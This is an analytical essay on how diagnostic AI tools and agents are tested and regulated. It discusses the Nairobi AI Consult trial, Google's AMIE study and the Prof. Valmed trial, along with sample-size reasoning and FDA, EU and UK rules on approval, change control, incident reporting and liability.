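A tool can raise diagnostic accuracy and still leave patients worse off. Suppose 1,000 people come to hospital with chest pain and their doctors diagnose 800 of them correctly. A new tool helps the doctors correctly diagnose 50 more cases of strained muscle or indigestion, but leads them to miss two heart attacks they would otherwise have caught. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84.8%, but the two patients whose heart attacks were missed may die, while most of the 50 would have recovered without a correct diagnosis.

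A trial therefore has to count missed dangerous diagnoses separately and record how long patients wait for treatment. It also has to count needless tests, since a tool that sent everyone for a heart scan would miss few heart attacks but would expose hundreds of people to unnecessary radiation and false alarms. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, because an earlier diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better treatment.

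### A randomised trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients. As an officer types up a visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious any problem seems. AI Consult is a single model that checks a clinician's work, but it isn't an agent because it doesn't question the patient, order tests or choose its own steps.

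Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and left 51 without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient could apply it to the next. The analysis covered 9,347 patients at 16 clinics.

Research assistants, who didn't know which group a patient was in, phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a late referral. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

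| Outcome within 14 days | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. In the first row, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, yet the odds ratio is below 1. This is probably because the statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. Adjusting for this is correct, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence that the tool helps, and the plausible range includes no effect.

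The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The tool had a clearer effect on what officers wrote. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI Consult were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, described this as better decision-making in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). That may be right, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement could be GPT-4o's wording. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in the particular treatments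 they examined, such as antibiotics for fever or drugs for high blood pressure.

An earlier study of almost the same tool at Penda had more promising results. According to OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the paper on that study, notes that the results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. The randomised trial included no such effort, so it is a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches a tool on.

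### Did officers follow the advice?

The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. They judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

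Officers left much of the good advice at least partly unused, so automation bias was not the main problem here. This underuse may be one reason why patients did no better. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

A 14-day follow-up can also miss the cases where a second opinion matters most. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a sign of a heart defect through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She believes that without AI Consult she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect. If the officer had missed it and the child had seemed well for the next two weeks, the trial's method would not have counted the case as a treatment failure.

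The result applies only loosely to diagnostic agents. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, the clinics already audited their staff's work, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A hospital with harder cases and a stronger system might see a larger benefit, or new kinds of harm. With agents too, though, better notes and sound advice don't guarantee healthier patients.

### Why rare harms need large samples

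Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to it. But they also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The tool's plausible effect on the odds of death or hospital admission ranges from a 70% reduction to nearly a doubling.

A standard formula gives the number of patients that a trial needs:

```
patients per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
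```

Here p is the rate of the event without the tool and q is the rate with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of patients needed grows quickly as the difference between p and q shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

| Change the trial should detect | Patients needed in total |
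|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 20 to 10 per 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure falls from 20 to 15 per 1,000 | 21,600 |
| Death or admission falls from 4 to 3 per 1,000 | 110,000 |
| A rare harm rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 470,000 |

These totals were calculated as if patients were independent of one another. But one officer's patients are all affected by that officer's habits, so Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1.5 times as many patients. Two outside academics calculated that finding a modest difference in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

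Researchers can reduce the number by combining rare and common events into one outcome, such as treatment failure. But a lingering cough then counts as much as a missed diagnosis. A tool that prevented ten return visits and caused two missed cases of meningitis would look like a success.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, is the closest thing to a diagnostic agent in these studies. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed patients up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. It counts as an agent because it kept a working list of diagnoses and used it to choose its questions, but it had no tools, so it couldn't open the patient's record, search the literature or order a test.

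At the end of each chat, AMIE gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor was supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment. A second doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, the AI had seriously upset the patient, or the patient asked. That doctor then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervising doctors didn't stop any of the 100 completed chats, but they did step in with remarks in some. In one, they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another they corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in *The Lancet* in October, reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. According to Hits Radio's *Study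 says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

### What no stops in 98 patients means

Two of the 100 patients didn't see the doctor as planned, so the analysis covers 98. If the true rate of chats that need stopping is p, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 98 times:

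| True rate | Chance of no stops in 98 chats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

If 1% of chats truly needed stopping, the study would still have had no stops more than a third of the time. By the usual convention, the result rules out only rates above about 3%, since a higher rate would have led to at least one stop more than 95% of the time. A stricter convention, which allows for error in both directions, puts the limit at 3.7%. At a rate of 3%, about 44 of the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study would have involved a chat that needed stopping.

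If no chats have been stopped, dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a rough upper limit on the rate of stops. To show that fewer than 1 chat in 1,000 needs stopping, Google would need about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

Even the 3% applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Patients also needed a computer and English as their main language. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so it provides no evidence on whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in a real patient. The president of the Royal College of GPs, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision.

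### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

Three doctors read each patient's record eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 and in its top seven for 88. In Google's earlier test with actors, a related version of AMIE ranked the right condition first in 81.7% of scenarios. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the patients and the versions differed, but 56% is probably a better guide to AMIE's accuracy in ordinary care.

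The accuracy figure may still be somewhat too high. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference standard was mostly the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list first. If the doctor adopted a wrong suggestion from AMIE, the study would have counted it as correct. Accuracy was a little lower among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant.

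Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. They found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective, which suggests that following AMIE's plans might lead to needless tests. The researchers didn't show AMIE's plans to patients or doctors, so nobody acted on them. The comparison favours the doctors because, besides reading AMIE's transcript, they could examine the patient and read the medical record.

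AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations but had no relation to whether the diagnosis was right. This matters for any scheme that relies on an agent to defer when it is unsure. The agents that deferred well on the Boston hospital records had test results to work from, whereas AMIE had only the patient's answers.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the *Lancet* paper for Google under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence for that headline is mainly what participants reported. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and doctors who gave interviews described patients who arrived with their thoughts in order. These reports are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same visits would have gone without AMIE. The study also switched halfway from Gemini 2.5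 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow.

### A certified tool on written cases

European regulators have cleared Prof. Valmed, a language model, for medical diagnosis, according to RheumNow. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes a model that retrieves medical sources before it answers. This gives it more information than AI Consult had, but it does not plan an investigation as an agent would.

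Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on a trial in which 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult cases of joint and autoimmune disease. One group used Prof. Valmed, while the other could use any resource except language models.

| Group | First diagnosis correct, before help | First diagnosis correct, after help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
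| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Other resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The doctors with Prof. Valmed were more than twice as fast but no more accurate. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases, exactly the score of the doctors who used it. They therefore had little extra accuracy to gain from it, unlike doctors using GPT-4, which scored 92% alone in the 2024 trial. These figures don't fit well with Yesil Science's view that the result is a sign that a model's ability gets lost when doctors use it.

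Doctors' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points after they consulted the AI, but it rose just as much in the control group, where doctors looked things up in the ordinary way. Without that group, the researchers could have credited the software for the improvement. The AMIE study has no safeguard against this mistake.

Saving almost two minutes per case would be valuable in a busy clinic, if the saving lasts. But reading a written case is a small part of a real consultation, and no patient was waiting for these doctors' answers. The trial did not measure treatment delays or harm.

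### Systems already in use

Companies have deployed medical chatbots, mostly with some human oversight. Alan's Mo, described earlier, is among the more tightly supervised. Brodeur and colleagues list several others. Hippocratic AI's agents talk to patients but do only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, and hand over to nurses when necessary. A system for online urgent care combines older machine-learning models with fixed rules to propose diagnoses and treatments, which a clinician then reviews. An earlier symptom checker from Babylon worked without supervision, and critics feared that it would misdiagnose patients.

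Widespread use alone is little evidence of safety, because a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may go to a different hospital a week later, and the company may never find out. To learn how often this happens, someone has to follow up with the patients, as the Kenyan researchers did by phone.

The results described earlier for DeepRare, MAI-DxO and MIRA come from existing records, published cases and simulated patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, comes with a table of eight studies that compare doctors with AI, including the one on MIRA. The commentary concludes that such findings don't establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care.

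The three studies above do little to fill that gap for tool-using agents. AMIE could only ask questions, AI Consult could only comment on a note, and Prof. Valmed's users were not treating patients. An agent with access to a hospital's record system could order the same dose of potassium twice if the system's reply to the first order were lost, but no AI system in these studies could have made that mistake.

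## What must be shown before clinical use, and who decides?

In the United States, a company may be able to sell a diagnostic agent to hospitals without first showing a regulator that it works. This depends on whether the agent legally counts as a medical device, and the company makes that judgment first.

### The American exemption

American law treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress added in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation of those conditions. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

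| Condition for exemption | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from medical equipment | It can read a radiologist's report, but not the scan |
| It works from medical information | Symptoms, single test results, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies all qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decision | It can give a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses, but can't direct the doctor or advise a patient |
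| It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | The doctor must be able to decide without relying mainly on the agent |

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. DeepRare would fail the first if it read a patient's gene file, because FDA counts a list of gene variants as a pattern. MIRA reads only the radiologist's words, which is allowed, but it places orders itself and so does more than support a doctor. AMIE would also fail, because it gives its diagnoses to patients. MAI-DxO might not count as a device if it only made suggestions to a doctor who had time to consider them and could see what they were based on.

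Small differences in what software does can determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. Software that interprets a ward patient's daily blood chemistry can be exempt, while software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of troponin results is a device. An agent chooses its own tools, so it could go from exempt to regulated in the middle of a case, for example by sending a scan to an image-analysis program. A company that wanted the exemption would have to remove such tools.

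FDA has recently become more permissive. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, but FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. That isn't obviously less safe, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the January changes to let more products reach the market without review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

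### Are citations enough for independent review?

For the fourth condition, FDA asks for more than an agent's reasons and sources. FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling also describe the intended patients, the inputs, how the developers built and validated the product, and anything missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review this information. That would exclude an agent for diagnosing strokes in an emergency department, however well it explained its reasoning.

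Two of FDA's examples fail because they leave out information. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't show which variables influenced the suggestion. The other ranks depression treatments using a database of studies but doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

DeepRare's links to its sources would help with the second problem. The first is much harder for a language model. If its explanation doesn't reflect how it reached its conclusion, the doctor is reviewing a justification rather than the basis for that conclusion.

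Even a faithful explanation may not be enough to prevent a wrong diagnosis. FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", so in the case of the four-year-old with aching legs, an explanation that left out the very low enzyme result would arguably fail. But if the explanation included the result and gave it too little weight, the product could satisfy every item in the guidance and still persuade the doctor of the wrong disease.

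So citations alone don't meet the condition, and a fuller explanation may meet it formally but not in practice. A company could test this by showing doctors some of the agent's wrong diagnoses, with the explanations it gave, and counting how many they reject. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". In the CORA study, most doctors who had the right answer gave it up when a source seemed to support the wrong one, and a product with that result would be hard to call independently reviewable.

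### Europe and Britain

EU law has no comparable exemption for software that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that its maker intends for diagnosis is a medical device, and Rule 11 sets its class according to the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent for hospital patients would probably be Class IIb or III. An independent organisation must assess any product in Class IIa or above before it is sold. The European Commission proposed a revision of the regulation in December 2025, so these classes may change.

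An agent that needs that assessment also counts as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Its maker will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep automatic logs, and design the agent so that a human can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. Industry groups wanted device law alone to cover such products. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise kept both sets of rules, although some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk duties.

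Those duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amendment postponing them was in force by the end of July. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so an agent that sorts patients in an emergency department may have to comply by the earlier date.

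Great Britain still has older device rules, and makers of many AI products declare them to be Class I, the lowest class, without outside review. A national commission set up by the regulator, the MHRA, thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In September 2026, the commission recommended staged authorisation, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A new product would start under close supervision in hospitals able to provide it, and would be allowed wider use if it performed well. These are still proposals, and the government has promised to respond.

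### What each stage of testing can reveal

FDA is considering a similar approach in a discussion paper published in August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. The fullest account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. Under the approach in FDA's paper, a product would need more evidence the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong output could do. A product that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

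Before any clinical stage, the company would test the finished product, not just the model inside it. The proposed tests cover many of the ways agents can fail, including false confidence, different answers on repeated runs, and failure to recognise a tool's error. They also check whether an agent pauses for a human before any irreversible action. A product would lose marks for sending everyone to an emergency department or for reassuring too readily.

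A hospital could then proceed in five stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own past cases | Accuracy on local patients, and whether the confidence threshold works there | Anything that depends on a live system or a real conversation |
| Silent running beside normal care | Late results, broken connections, and records that are incomplete at the time of decision | How doctors react to the advice |
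| Small supervised study | Confusing explanations, extra work, and frequent errors | Rare harms, and whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Whether care with the agent is better than care without it | Very rare harms, and the effects of later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Rare harms and declining performance | Patients who go elsewhere after a wrong diagnosis |

Silent running means that the agent works on current patients while its output stays hidden from the people treating them. This suits a program that only reads the record, but it is a problem for an agent that requests tests, because the agent never gets the result of a test the doctors don't order. Suppose this happens in 40 of 100 cases, and the agent is right in 54 of the other 60. Its accuracy on those 60 is 90%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The 60 are probably easier cases too,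 because in those the doctors ordered the tests that the agent requested.

An agent running silently can't place orders, so this stage won't show what it does when the reply to an order is lost. The hospital needs to test that by planting faults in a copy of its record system before the agent can write to the real one. It makes sense for a doctor to approve every order in the first supervised study, even if the company eventually wants doctors to review only flagged cases.

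The results of each stage should determine whether the agent moves to the next. An agent that misses too many dangerous diseases in past cases should not be tried on patients. A good result justifies only the next stage, since better notes did not clearly make patients healthier in the Kenyan trial. FDA's paper suggests that many products wouldn't need a prospective study. That is reasonable for a tool that retrieves guidelines, but much less so for an agent that chooses tests.

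Researchers who publish results from these stages have checklists of what to disclose. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care, and its items include the exact model version. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in real care, and its items include how people used the system, what errors occurred, and whether the system changed during the study. AMIE's switch to a faster model halfway through its study is an example of such a change.

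None of these four guidelines is specific to agents. A paper could probably follow them and still omit which tools were available, what each one returned, or the date of a web search. Fan and colleagues propose a staged pathway for medical agents that links testing to reporting guidelines and governance. It would be even more useful with a shared rule that researchers publish complete trajectories, at least for cases without private data.

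### Approving something that keeps changing

Unlike a drug's ingredients, an agent's components may change after approval, and its maker doesn't control all the components that change.

| Part | How it can change | What the maker or hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier adjusts or withdraws it | Fix the version by contract, and re-test before switching |
| Instructions and retry rules | The agent's maker edits them | Re-run stored cases, including planted tool faults |
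| Hospital tools | The laboratory renames a test or changes its units | Re-run every stored case that uses the tool |
| Web sources | Someone edits or removes a page | Save the text the agent read, with the date |

The agent should be re-tested after any change listed in the first three rows, after a change in the mix of patients, such as when a cancer ward opens, and after doctors notice a run of errors.

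A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for some changes in advance. It describes the planned changes, the tests an update must pass, and the possible effects on safety. If an update stays within the approved plan, the company can release it without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

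The test in the plan has to look beyond average accuracy. Suppose a company replaces its agent's language model and runs both versions on the same 500 stored cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 400 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 45 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, so the update would pass a rule that only forbids a drop in accuracy. But 25 patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis. If several of them have sepsis, and most of the 30 improvements are in mild infections, the update makes the agent more dangerous. Some of these 25 errors may only reflect variation between runs. The company can check this by running the old version twice and counting how many diagnoses change from right to wrong.

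In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the related criticism that FDA's paper discusses at length how to test these products, but not how a company should set the pass mark for a system whose outputs vary. She is right that this question should come first. If a plan doesn't specify how many newly missed cases of sepsis are acceptable, the company is left to decide after seeing the results.

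The supplier of the language model may also change it without telling the agent's maker. Innolitics suggests re-running a fixed set of tests every night to catch this. The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary file in which suppliers could confidentially describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. Suppliers have little reason to volunteer such information, so a hospital or device maker would do better to require notice of model changes by contract.

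No plan can list every future edit to the web, so an agent could instead search a dated copy of approved guidelines that the maker updates and re-tests each month. The agent would miss a drug warning issued since the last update, unless the maker had a faster way to add urgent changes. For most diagnoses, a source that is a few weeks old seems less risky than a live page that nobody has checked.

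### When a patient is harmed

Suppose a patient receives 80 units of potassium instead of 40 because an agent repeated an order. The patient's record shows both orders but not why there were two. The agent's trajectory shows that the first request timed out and the agent sent it again, and the version record shows that the maker had changed the retry rules two days earlier. The hospital can then search its other trajectories for a timeout followed by a second order, and may find cases where a nurse caught the duplicate before it harmed the patient.

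This works only if the hospital stored what the tools returned at the time. Running the case again may not reproduce the error, because the model, the record and the web pages may have changed. Trajectories also contain much of a patient's medical history, so they need the same protection as the record.

In the US, a hospital must tell FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to FDA. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if a patient has died. These duties apply to devices, so if an agent in the US is exempt from device regulation, its errors may never reach the regulator, and other hospitals may not hear about them. The exemption therefore removes a source of evidence after sale as well as before it.

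In Britain, staff and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The commission wants to improve the scheme and let the public search for incidents by product. It also wants manufacturers to report declining performance, which matters because an agent can get slowly worse without making any single error serious enough to report.

The law is less clear about who pays. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so an agent can't be liable itself. That leaves the doctor who accepted the diagnosis, the hospital that installed the agent, the agent's maker, and possibly the supplier of the model. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence.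 It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. In the US, claims depend mostly on state malpractice and product liability law.

The fourth American condition could complicate such claims. To qualify for the exemption, a company must intend doctors to rely on their own judgement, and it could cite that intention in court to argue that the doctor was responsible. This would be unfair to a doctor who had two minutes to check an hour of an agent's work. The British commission recommends contracts that set out which risks the maker and the hospital must each control, so that front-line staff don't bear all the responsibility. The hospital should also settle in advance who keeps the trajectories, because a patient's lawyer will need them.

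### Too early or too late?

Companies and their advisers argue that strict rules can harm patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools, particularly for people with poor access to care. Innolitics adds that the cost of studies before sale can bankrupt a company, and that a study tests one version on one population, while monitoring continues as long as the product is in use.

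In its paper, FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for better monitoring afterwards. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Lenz points out that FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

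The case for bringing agents into clinical use quickly is strongest where doctors are scarce. A patient who would otherwise see nobody may be better off with an agent that is right 80% of the time, even if a specialist would be right more often. The fair comparison is with the care the patient would actually get. American hospitals also make diagnostic errors that cause serious harm, if Newman-Toker and colleagues' estimate is even roughly correct.

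Where doctors are scarce, fewer people can catch the agent's mistakes, repeat a doubtful test, or treat a patient whom the agent has harmed. An agent that is safe in Boston with a doctor watching every chat may not be safe in a clinic where the nearest doctor is three hours away. The benefit lost by delaying clinical use is only a guess until someone measures it. Monitoring after sale is a poor substitute for testing beforehand because it usually has no comparison group.

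Suppose a network of clinics treats 100,000 patients a year, and ten in every 1,000 suffer serious harm from a wrong diagnosis. An agent might lower that rate to eight or raise it to 12, and the network doesn't know which. Waiting a year would lead to 200 avoidable harms in the first case, and using the agent for every patient that year would cause 200 in the second. If the network instead gives the agent to a random half of its clinicians, there would be about 100 avoidable harms a year in either case. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a difference of this size takes about 70,000 to 85,000 patients, or somewhat over 100,000 after allowing for differences between clinicians, so the network would have a reasonable chance of an answer in little more than a year.

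For an agent that has done well in the earlier stages, this seems better than either waiting or a general release. The Kenyan trial showed that busy clinics with few doctors can run such a study. The study would be harder to justify for an agent that places orders without approval, because its errors can reach patients before anyone can stop them.
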